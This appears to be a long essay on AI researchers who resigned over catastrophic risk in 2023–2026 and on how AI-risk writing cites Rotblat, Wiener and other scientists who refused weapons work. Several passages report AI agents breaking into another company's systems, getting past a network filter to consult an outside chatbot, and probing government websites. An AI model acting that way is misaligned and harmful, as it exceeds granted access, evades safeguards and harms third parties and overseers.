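Far fewer people have left AI companies over catastrophic risk than signed that letter in July 2026. The best-known are Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023; Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024; and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026.

Leaving an AI company does not always mean refusing to build AI. Coxon trained models, so he withdrew from capabilities work. Kokotajlo forecast how AI would develop and studied how to govern it, so OpenAI lost someone who was trying to reduce the danger. Hinton had done as much as anyone alive to make modern AI possible, but by 2023 he was 75 and worked for Google part-time.

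### Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023

Hinton worked for about fifty years on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. For much of that time, most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs, and Google bought their small company the next year. He then divided his time between Google and the university. He was doing capabilities work, though much of it was basic research that he published.

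Geoffrey Hinton explained his departure from Google in The New York Times on 1 May 2023. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. The article implied that he had left in order to criticise Google. Hinton corrected this the same day, writing that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that involved remembering lots of details, so he might have retired soon even without his concerns about AI.

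Hinton told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This excuse is less convincing for him than for most researchers, because few people kept working on neural networks through the decades when they were unpopular. Someone else would probably have made them succeed eventually, but the field might have taken years longer without him.

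In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then paid for most American AI research. Like the physicists who signed the SDI pledge, he objected to the source of the money but continued his research.

Hinton gave up little by leaving Google, since he was already eminent and past the usual retirement age. There is no sign that his departure slowed Google's work on AI. He became one of the most prominent people warning about AI, and his warnings were taken more seriously after he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Weeks after resigning, he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He could probably have signed it as an employee, because the head of Google DeepMind did. But he had held back from signing earlier letters while he worked for Google, so resigning seems to have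 made him more willing to speak out.

### Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and forecasting. He wrote that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can. Like Rotblat, he had taken part on a condition and stopped believing that it held, although his condition concerned his own employer rather than an enemy.

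OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them indefinitely from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Vox reported in May 2024 that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was around 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

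Within about a week of the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he had been ready to lose them and could not have known that the company would change its policy.

OpenAI's change of policy is the clearest effect any of these departures has had on a company. Kokotajlo was only partly responsible for it, because OpenAI changed its terms only after journalists published them, and several other people had left its safety teams that spring. He was useful to the journalists because he had not signed the terms and could talk. Coxon now criticises OpenAI in public while holding shares in it, which would have been much riskier under the old terms. The new policy covers how OpenAI treats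 people who leave and does not limit how fast it develops AI.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. He then started the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop.

### Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026

Coxon's case is the closest to Rotblat's, because he was helping to build the technology he feared. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and tried commodity trading before he joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes a former colleague, Will DePue, as saying that Coxon's job in pretraining was "building the brain", which others then trained to behave. DePue remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal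 about safety. A friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed.

Coxon was already worried about machines that surpass people, but he said he had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if they ever needed to. This was in effect his condition for taking part, and it was difficult to check. Rotblat could learn from an intelligence report that Germany had no bomb, but no single piece of news could settle whether governments had failed to act in time, because Coxon could always decide that the time had not yet come.

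In May 2026 Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety than OpenAI. Then agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He thought that safety staff helped the company compete, whatever their research achieved.

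#### His case against the companies

When he resigned on 8 September, Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, Nolan reports, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon's main argument in the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, was that a company that accepts the race is betting everyone's lives on the belief that it is the best one to win. He thought this bet could be reasonable only for someone extraordinarily confident that there was no better course. He lacked that confidence because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more feasible. He was more pessimistic about other countries, and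 suggested that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. This was a forecast, and colleagues with the same evidence could reasonably disagree. For the same reason, he rejects the word "whistleblower", which both his supporters and his critics use. He says he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

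Two months later, on 13 November, Coxon said that a chart of Anthropic's "compute multiplier" for pretraining had been another important factor in his decision to leave, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the chart was in its presentation to investors. A multiplier of 4 means that the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Successive gains multiply, so two improvements of that size would reduce the computing power needed to a sixteenth.

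The chart has a logarithmic scale, so each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on such a scale, and a line that bends upwards means the growth rate is rising. Coxon thought the line bent upwards. But Anthropic left the numbers off the axis and explained in a footnote that it had placed the points using internal approximations, for illustration only. Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, thought this made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote standard legal wording. Coxon conceded that the chart did not strictly show that software alone could cause a runaway increase in intelligence.

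The chart runs to October 2026, so he cannot have seen the final version before he left. He had presumably seen earlier figures. He says he will keep to his confidentiality agreement, although he wishes he could discuss the absolute numbers. If he had seen earlier figures, he could say that he thought the race was dangerous but could not publish some of his best evidence. Parnas did not have this problem because his case did not depend on secrets.

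#### What he asked other researchers to do

Coxon ended his thread by asking researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not tell anyone to resign, though Nolan describes the appeal as a call to follow his lead. A researcher could call for different conditions and keep the job. "It's happening anyway" is a short form of the replaceability argument, which Coxon was asking researchers not to treat as decisive.

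Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he acknowledged his resignation would not slow the race by itself, but does not quote him. This would be consistent with his other statements. At the protest outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November, he said that only political action would slow the companies down.

Forlini (2026) criticized him in Fortune for not saying what people should do about the danger. That was a little unfair, since he had mentioned coordination and a possible ban in the thread, but he had not said who should impose a ban or how long it should last. He has since become more specific. He wants Anthropic to refuse to develop models that build their own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, and he has asked for a pause on the most advanced models in 2027.

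#### What it cost him

Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months, and its employees must stay six months before any shares vest. He therefore gave up shares he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked losing shares he already owned. Coxon's shares may still have been worth a lot, because investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public that November.

He kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise isn't evidence of his motives in September, because he made it two months later and under pressure. The shares he lost at Anthropic are better evidence, since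 nobody was watching when he made that decision.

#### How colleagues and companies answered

Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. Some of Coxon's former colleagues did comment. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Queally (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee, apparently Hubinger, who said the risk from present models was low but worried about the much more powerful systems that might come from AI improving itself.

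Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he also said Coxon had been criticising the pace of the whole industry, not Anthropic in particular. Amodei was partly right. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* records that Coxon thought the company's safety efforts were sincere. But Coxon had also written that neither company was acting responsibly, which Amodei's description omits.

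Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics suspect a coordinated plan to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They point out that a network of non-profit researchers, some with funders connected to the effective altruism movement, quickly spread his posts. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and asked friends and people in AI safety for advice afterwards. Both accounts could be true, because people can organise publicity for a decision they did not prompt.

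### Resignations for other reasons

Lists of people who left AI companies over safety often include Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, who both resigned publicly in February 2026. Neither clearly left over catastrophic risk from AI.

Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse of its models. He warned in his letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said that he hoped to study poetry. He also said that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't say what, if anything, the company had done wrong. The letter doesn't make clear how much his decision to leave had to do with the risk of AI killing people, and the work he left was safety research.

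Hitzig, an economist who worked on research at OpenAI, was much clearer about her reasons. She objected to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that people had told the chatbot their fears and private troubles, and that a business built on advertising would have an incentive to exploit what they had shared. Her complaint is serious, but it does not depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

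Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, less than two weeks before Coxon, his former teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton wrote afterwards that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people and that "we may not survive this". His fear was much the same as Coxon's, but he went on to do related work outside an AI company, at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

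Of the six people discussed here, only Coxon gave up a full-time job making models more capable. A headline that describes all six as researchers who quit over safety is loosely accurate, but it suggests a movement of people refusing to build AI.

### The people who signed and stayed

In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists some of the senior signatories, including Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

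The signatories and Coxon wanted much the same thing, a way for all the companies to slow down together, but they disagreed about what to do until then. Someone who signs can keep training models, and most signatories presumably have. The SDI pledge was more demanding, since its signers promised not to accept SDI funding.

An employee took little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed. But the executives' signatures are useful, because a company that fears slowing down alone needs to know that its rivals would consider slowing down too, and it can't learn that from a single resignation.

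### What the resignations changed

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread so far when so many earlier warnings had not. Hindustan Times suggests that the post came amid a growing number of worrying events, which seems right, since the hacking incidents had been in the news all summer. Otherwise, a Nobel-winning pioneer would be a more obvious person to listen to than a little-known 27-year-old.

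Several things happened around the same time, and it is easy to credit Coxon with too many of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link with Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | None, because he had not yet resigned |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for slower development | None, for the same reason |
| 8–9 September | Hubinger and Marks confirm publicly that AI developers fear extinction | Direct, because they were replying to him |
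| 12 September | Amodei publishes a plan for slowing development | Possible |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | None known |
| 5 October | New York City Council hears evidence on AI | Direct for his own testimony |
| 18 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public | No visible effect on the sale |

The August pauses followed the incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside systems. Nolan says the companies acted partly in response to growing concern among their staff, including the July letter. If that is right, employees who stayed had more to do with the pauses than anyone who left. The pauses were limited, since OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

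OpenAI's pause in late September came after Coxon's post, but journalists gave other causes. Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. Public alarm may have made the company more cautious than it would have been in the spring, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

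Coxon's influence is hardest to judge in the case of Amodei's plan. Amodei published it four days after the resignation, and Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed it. The plan called for outside evaluators inside the companies, limits agreed among AI companies in democratic countries, and later coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so he didn't need Coxon to persuade him that slowing down might be necessary. Our best guess is that the public reaction affected when he published, and perhaps how much attention the plan received, more than what he believed.

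Members of Congress used Coxon's resignation to promote their existing proposals. ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA tras dimisión* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders repeated his plan to introduce a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass a milder bill she had written with a Republican. It is too early to say whether the resignation helped either of them.

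Coxon's testimony to the New York City Council was a more definite result. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to appear, and Kokotajlo testified by video at the same hearing. Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but would not be enough without a slowdown. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* (The Business Times) reports that one of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. That would lower the financial cost of speaking out for some insiders, but it would not have covered Coxon, who did not accuse anyone of a violation.

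There is no public evidence that Anthropic's research slowed when Coxon left. In the investor presentation, co-founder Tom Brown said the company expected its model Claude to start finding ways to make training more efficient, which would make people in Coxon's old job easier to replace.

Attention to Coxon himself has fallen sharply. His post in November about the chart passed a million views, roughly one per cent of what his resignation received. But a resignation's effect on other researchers may not show for a long time. Coxon says he took note when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI's safety team, and before leaving Anthropic he went to see Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was right. But Coxon kept training models for more than two years after Kokotajlo resigned, and anyone he has persuaded could take just as long to quit.

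## Why writing about AI risk cites these scientists

Coxon could visit Kokotajlo and ask him about quitting, but researchers learn about Rotblat and Wiener from essays, talks and forum posts. What they learn depends on why the writer told the story. Several texts about AI risk present these scientists as examples, but hardly any tell the reader to resign.

### What the writers use them to argue

One of the earliest pieces on AI risk to cite these scientists is a 2013 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed the dangers of advanced AI long before most researchers took them seriously. The post profiles about a dozen scientists and inventors, from Leonardo da Vinci, who would not publish his plans for submarines, to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who in 2000 called for limits on AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Rotblat and Wiener get a few paragraphs each. The writer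 wanted researchers to accept some responsibility for how other people use their work, and left readers to decide which of the scientists had acted well.

Arthur Galston, a botanist on the list, would have disagreed with Wiener. The US military built on his research to develop Agent Orange, the herbicide it sprayed in Vietnam. Galston campaigned against the spraying until President Nixon stopped it. He had once thought scientists could stay innocent by avoiding any project with harmful uses, but he came to believe that almost any finding could be misused and that scientists should therefore stay involved with their discoveries "to the end".

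Some commenters were suspicious, and one accused the writer of making excuses for their employer, a nonprofit working on AI risk that published little of its research. The writer replied that secrecy was only one of the options in the post. The discussion also included a version of the replaceability argument, that a scientist who resigned probably wouldn't change which subjects got funding or how many people were available to do the work.

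A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pairs Leo Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union might have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961. That year a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. The essay argues that clever, well-meaning people twice helped speed up a dangerous weapon because they were wrong about what the enemy was doing, and that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China.

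That essay mentions Rotblat only briefly, to show how secrecy kept the other scientists from learning why he had left. A reader mentioned him again in the comments, adding that people who have put years into a project will be slow to abandon it even after the reason for it is gone. The writer agreed that stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it.

Michael Nielsen, who has worked on AI and did research unrelated to weapons at Los Alamos in 1997 and 1998, compared AI researchers with weapons scientists in a talk before a private screening of *Oppenheimer*. Many in the audience worked on AI. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023), the published talk, describes his meeting with a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and they replied that "in the meantime I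 get to have a nice house and car".

Nielsen then sketched four kinds of moral choice, which *Linkpost Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces in full:

- **Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall** gave the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks both were probably trying to do right and made a terrible error of judgement.
- **Robert Wilson** joined on principle because of Nazi Germany, stayed after it surrendered, and regretted it.
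- **Oppenheimer** mixed real fear of the Nazis with ambition, and his later explanations sound to Nielsen like self-justification.
- **Rotblat** left, although he didn't think it would affect the project.

Nielsen uses Rotblat to attack the replaceability argument, which holds that taking part must be acceptable if one person's refusal can't change the outcome. He admits the argument tempts him, but says Rotblat's example shows it is wrong, because a private decision that seemed unimportant eventually led to Pugwash. That conclusion is too strong. Nobody knows whether Rotblat would have helped to found Pugwash if he had stayed until August 1945, and Bethe worked for a test ban after staying on two bomb projects. Nielsen's claim that choices can have effects nobody foresees is better supported, but those effects can also be bad, as his own example of Fuchs shows.

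The mathematician Y Cooper wrote for Scientific American in December 2024, just after AI pioneers had won Nobel prizes and survivors of the atomic bombings had won the Peace Prize. Cooper had become uneasy about the social effects of AI research while working at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The institute's director, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life for guidance. After reading three biographies of him, Cooper was sure only of not wanting a life like his, and chose Rotblat and Meitner as better models.

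Cooper's modern parallels have little to do with extinction. Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI because it trained models on copyrighted work without paying, a stance Cooper calls "evocative of Rotblat". Cooper compares Meredith Whittaker to Meitner. In 2018, Whittaker spoke out at Google against a contract to develop AI for military drones, and the staff eventually got the company to drop it. Unlike Meitner, Whittaker objected from inside an organisation, with many colleagues on her side. Cooper argues more generally that society should honour researchers who pay attention to what their work does, whether or not they resign.

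The longest treatment of Rotblat is a tribute posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on his birthday. It discusses why he was the only scientist to leave, and suggests that his circumstances helped as well as his courage. He had thought through the arguments for a bomb by himself before anyone recruited him. He was also less absorbed in life at Los Alamos than most, partly because he was a foreigner living with the Chadwicks and was worried about his family.

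As a result, before starting any project that raises ethical doubts or will take three months or more, the writer plans to write down the reasons for doing it and what would justify leaving, and to show the notes to someone trustworthy. The writer also listed features of Los Alamos that might make people ignore their doubts: secrecy, urgency, admiration for the leaders, a playful atmosphere and a young staff.

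#### A direct appeal to quit

Another LessWrong post does ask staff at AI companies to leave. It says they are clever enough to see through their leaders' promises and can quit today. It doesn't mention Rotblat, Wiener or any other weapons scientist.

The first commenter thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone, but still disagreed. The commenter argued that a worried researcher's replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities work and care much less about the danger, so it would be better to stay and be ready for a day when many staff could press their bosses for a pause. The writer then proposed a strike. The commenter thought a strike would just get people fired for now, but might achieve something in a year or two. They agreed that a union was worth considering, though it might put salaries first.

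Another commenter objected to the tone. Telling people that they already agree with you assumes that the right answer is obvious and that they are deceiving themselves, and either assumption may be false. The commenter compared it to a Christian telling an atheist that he already knows God exists. The objection is fair, and it also applies to using Rotblat's story, since it is easy to infer from it that everyone who stayed at Los Alamos knew that staying was wrong.

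#### Appeals to governments

Many of the appeals in 2026 used other parts of nuclear history. In July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met for three days at the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo to discuss AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they issued a declaration on 16 July, when the meeting ended. The declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), asks governments, companies and international organisations to make possible a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". It also says that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement in AI without the means to monitor and halt it.

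The laureates quoted the 1955 Russell-Einstein manifesto, which Rotblat signed, but they didn't name Rotblat or Wiener. Pugwash, Rotblat's organisation, took an interest in the meeting, as its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) shows. The declaration takes the same approach as Rotblat's later work, in which he tried to get governments to agree on limits, and doesn't call for researchers to resign.

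Journalists and campaigners made similar choices. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* notes that many people were comparing the latest warnings about AI with those of the 1940s, when leading scientists called for international control of the bomb. Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) reports that by December, campaigners for a freeze on AI development had taken the Nuclear Freeze movement of the late 1970s and 1980s as their model. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, and relied on large numbers of ordinary people. Rothman is hostile to the AI campaigners and calls them dogmatic, but he has no obvious reason to misreport which precedent they chose.

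### How often people cite them

Nobody seems to have counted how often writing about AI risk cites Rotblat, Wiener or the other scientists who refused weapons work. The closest thing is a review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found 43 studies that met her criteria.

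Those studies are mostly about arms races, treaties, inspection agencies and controls on materials. Hatz's review does cover one case of withholding, in a 2015 study by Katja Grace of Szilard's efforts before the war to persuade physicists to keep their fission research secret. Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. But Hatz was counting studies that compare AI with nuclear technology, so her figure doesn't measure how popular Rotblat is. A forum post praising him would have been outside her review unless it also made recommendations about AI governance.

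The texts described above are too few to generalize from, and several are included because they discuss these scientists. They still show that mentioning Rotblat is only loosely connected with advising researchers to leave.

| Text | Rotblat | Wiener | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong profiles, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Consider how people will use their work |
| Essay on mistaken races, 2022 | Briefly | No | Check that a race is real before joining it |
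| Nielsen | Yes | No | Examine their own choices |
| Scientific American | Yes | No | Follow colleagues who weigh the effects of their work |
| Birthday tribute | Yes | No | Decide beforehand what would make them leave |
| LessWrong appeal to company staff | No | No | Quit |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | No | No | Act with governments to reduce the risks |

None of these writers mentions Parnas or the SDI pledge. That is odd, because Parnas was a computer scientist who resigned publicly, and the pledge is the best example of scientists jointly refusing weapons research.

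### Why these scientists

Nielsen says people who work on AI while worrying deeply about it seem to be in a situation like that of the Manhattan Project's scientists. The 2013 post and Cooper's article also start from the fear that scientists will help cause a disaster. This fear is probably the main reason writers turn to the history of the bomb, but it would be as good a reason to cite Oppenheimer as Rotblat.

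The 2022 essay gives a more specific reason, that the belief in a race turned out to be false. Many people at AI companies justify their work by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first, so a famous race that turned out to have no other competitor is an uncomfortable precedent for them. This explains interest in Rotblat, who left on hearing that Germany had no bomb, but not in Meitner or Wiener, because neither based a refusal on the state of a race.

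Rotblat seems to appeal to writers on AI risk as a lone dissenter. The tribute says the puzzle was why only one person left, and Nielsen praises the courage it must have taken to turn his back on his most important colleagues. Neither says that a lone dissenter makes a better story than a crowd, but the neglect of the SDI pledge, which had thousands of signers and no hero, suggests it.

It is also an inference that Rotblat's Nobel Prize led writers to cite him. Cooper argues that scientists learn from prizes whom to admire, and both Cooper and Nielsen mention that Rotblat won one, but neither says that this is why they chose him. A comparison with Rasetti gives the idea some support. Rasetti refused earlier and gave up a prominent post, then spent his later years studying fossils and flowers. These texts mention him only in a comment under the birthday tribute, where a reader points out that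 he and Meitner had refused to join at all. But Meitner never won a Nobel Prize either, and Cooper made her a model. General fame seems to matter more than the prize, and Meitner was already famous for helping to explain fission.

Writers on AI risk were citing these scientists before the film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023, so the film can't be the original cause. The LessWrong profiles are ten years older than the film, and the essay on mistaken races is about a year older. Cooper mentions the film, but Dijkgraaf's advice about Oppenheimer must also predate it, because Dijkgraaf left the institute early in 2022. The film did prompt some later discussion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can we become wisdom the preserver of worlds* (2023) linked it to AI on the eve of its release, Alta Journal asked what it could mean to a generation that greets each new technology with excitement, and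 a screening led Nielsen to give his talk. The film also brought the Manhattan Project to a much larger audience, although Rotblat isn't a character in it.

Books may have influenced people who work on AI more than the film did. The essay on mistaken races relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and on Ellsberg's memoir. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post, says that reading Rhodes has been popular in the past couple of years, especially after *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay, predicted a Manhattan Project for AI. In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, someone who works on AI governance writes that AI developers like the book because much of it is about doing science and engineering while thinking about the consequences.

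People in power have also encouraged the comparison. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison has now prevailed over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Cooper refers to the plans for a new Manhattan Project, and to Geoffrey Hinton's use of Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet". Once AI leaders compare themselves with Oppenheimer, their critics have an obvious reason to bring up the man who left the Manhattan Project. But writing from 2013 and 2022 had already cited scientists who withdrew from weapons research, so these statements too can only have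 added to an existing habit.

Some writers cite these scientists to make points other than the case for refusal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Szilard read this the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The paper uses the story to show that experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. Szilard also urged secrecy, promoted the bomb and petitioned against its use, so writers can choose whichever of these suits their argument.

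### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

AI researchers have a reason to pay attention to Wiener that is unrelated to the bomb. He helped found the study of automatic control, and "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which he published in *Science* in May 1960, contains an early version of the problem that Hubinger and his colleagues now work on.

Wiener thought learning machines had already disproved the common belief that a machine can't do anything its maker didn't put into it. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played draughts and improved with practice until it could beat him. A person may know how such a machine learns and still not know what it will do next. The machine also works much faster than a person can think, so it may finish before anyone understands what it is doing.

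Wiener then turned to stories about magic. In one of them, a couple wish on a monkey's paw for £200 and get it as compensation for the death of their son. The wish comes true exactly as they worded it, and they hadn't thought to add that they wanted their son alive, because no human helper would have needed telling. Wiener feared that people would give machines orders of this kind. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might pursue victory on points even if this destroyed the country it was supposed to defend.

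A badly stated purpose need not matter much in a slow machine, because people can watch the machine and correct it. Wiener concluded that if they can't interfere in time, they had better be sure "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His argument applies to any fast and capable machine with an incomplete instruction and no good way to stop it, even if the machine isn't conscious or hostile.

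Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He denied that machines had wills or could originate anything, and held that his program only carried out the intentions of the people who wrote and ran it. His reply is effective against stories of machines that turn on their masters. It is weaker against Wiener's main worry, that a machine could do harm by following its instructions exactly, as the paw does in the story. Much of their disagreement was about whether people can foresee everything their instructions imply.

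The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's sentence in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling advanced AI. Wiener is a natural person to quote because he foresaw the technical problem, acted on his conscience, and was too eminent to dismiss as a crank.

Wiener's refusal and his warning were about different dangers. In 1947 he refused to help with missiles that he expected to work exactly as the military intended, while in 1960 he was worried about machines that would do things nobody wanted. Citing the two together can easily give the false impression that he gave up research because machines might escape human control. In his 1960 essay, he asked readers to use their imagination to foresee where their work would lead, not to stop doing it. By then he had long believed that suppressing automatic control was futile.

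The LessWrong profiles include another refusal that is closer to AI because it concerned automation. According to the post, General Electric asked Wiener in 1949 to advise its managers on automation and teach its engineers, and he declined because he thought this would put people out of work. His refusal is therefore a better precedent for a researcher worried about jobs than for one worried about extinction.

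### What the retellings leave out

Many of the errors in these texts are harmless. The 2022 essay quotes Ellsberg as saying that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation, but Rotblat said they threatened him with arrest. The LessWrong profiles say that the military tried to recruit the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson to work on poison gas during the Second World War. But Richardson, a pacifist, had left the Meteorological Office in 1920, when it came under the Air Ministry. Neither mistake would change a reader's decision about a job.

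Other omissions do change the lesson. Rotblat said that he heard about the German programme from Chadwick, who saw intelligence that most of the physicists did not. The reader who brought up Rotblat under the essay on mistaken races leaves this out and says that everyone at Los Alamos had the information that Rotblat acted on. That would mean his colleagues had merely failed to face the facts, and that AI researchers need more courage. Rotblat's account makes it at least as important for them to find out what the people in charge know, or to work somewhere that will tell them.

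Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, before Los Alamos opened. Cooper writes that the German effort stopped in 1944, which is roughly when the Allies found out. His date implies that the scientists joined for a good reason that later expired, but the race had hardly existed since before most of them arrived. Someone who promises to leave when a race ends may therefore need a way to check whether it is happening at all.

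Cooper and Nielsen both go quickly from Rotblat's departure to Pugwash and the Nobel Prize. Neither mentions that the bombing of Hiroshima made him campaign, or that he waited forty years to explain in print why he had left. A reader could conclude that his resignation inspired other scientists during the arms race. It may have strengthened his own resolve, but it can hardly have inspired people who didn't know the reason for it.

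These accounts also don't mention that Rotblat could not promise to refuse weapons work if he faced the choice again. Cooper treats him and Meitner as if they had taken the same position. A researcher who follows Meitner would never take the job, while one who follows Rotblat might take it and leave when circumstances changed. The difference is large for someone who already works at an AI company.

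Nielsen may also be wrong that Wilson half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, since Wilson himself recalled that the idea didn't come up. In Nielsen's version, Wilson saw the choice and made the wrong one. But if Wilson remembered correctly, he never noticed that he had a choice, and the tribute's advice to write down in advance what would make you leave would have helped him more than an appeal to his conscience.

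Stories also lose their qualifications as people pass them on. The birthday tribute describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project "on moral grounds". An automatic summary posted underneath says he was the only one to leave voluntarily, which is certainly false, since people were constantly quitting such a large project.

### The refusers nobody chooses

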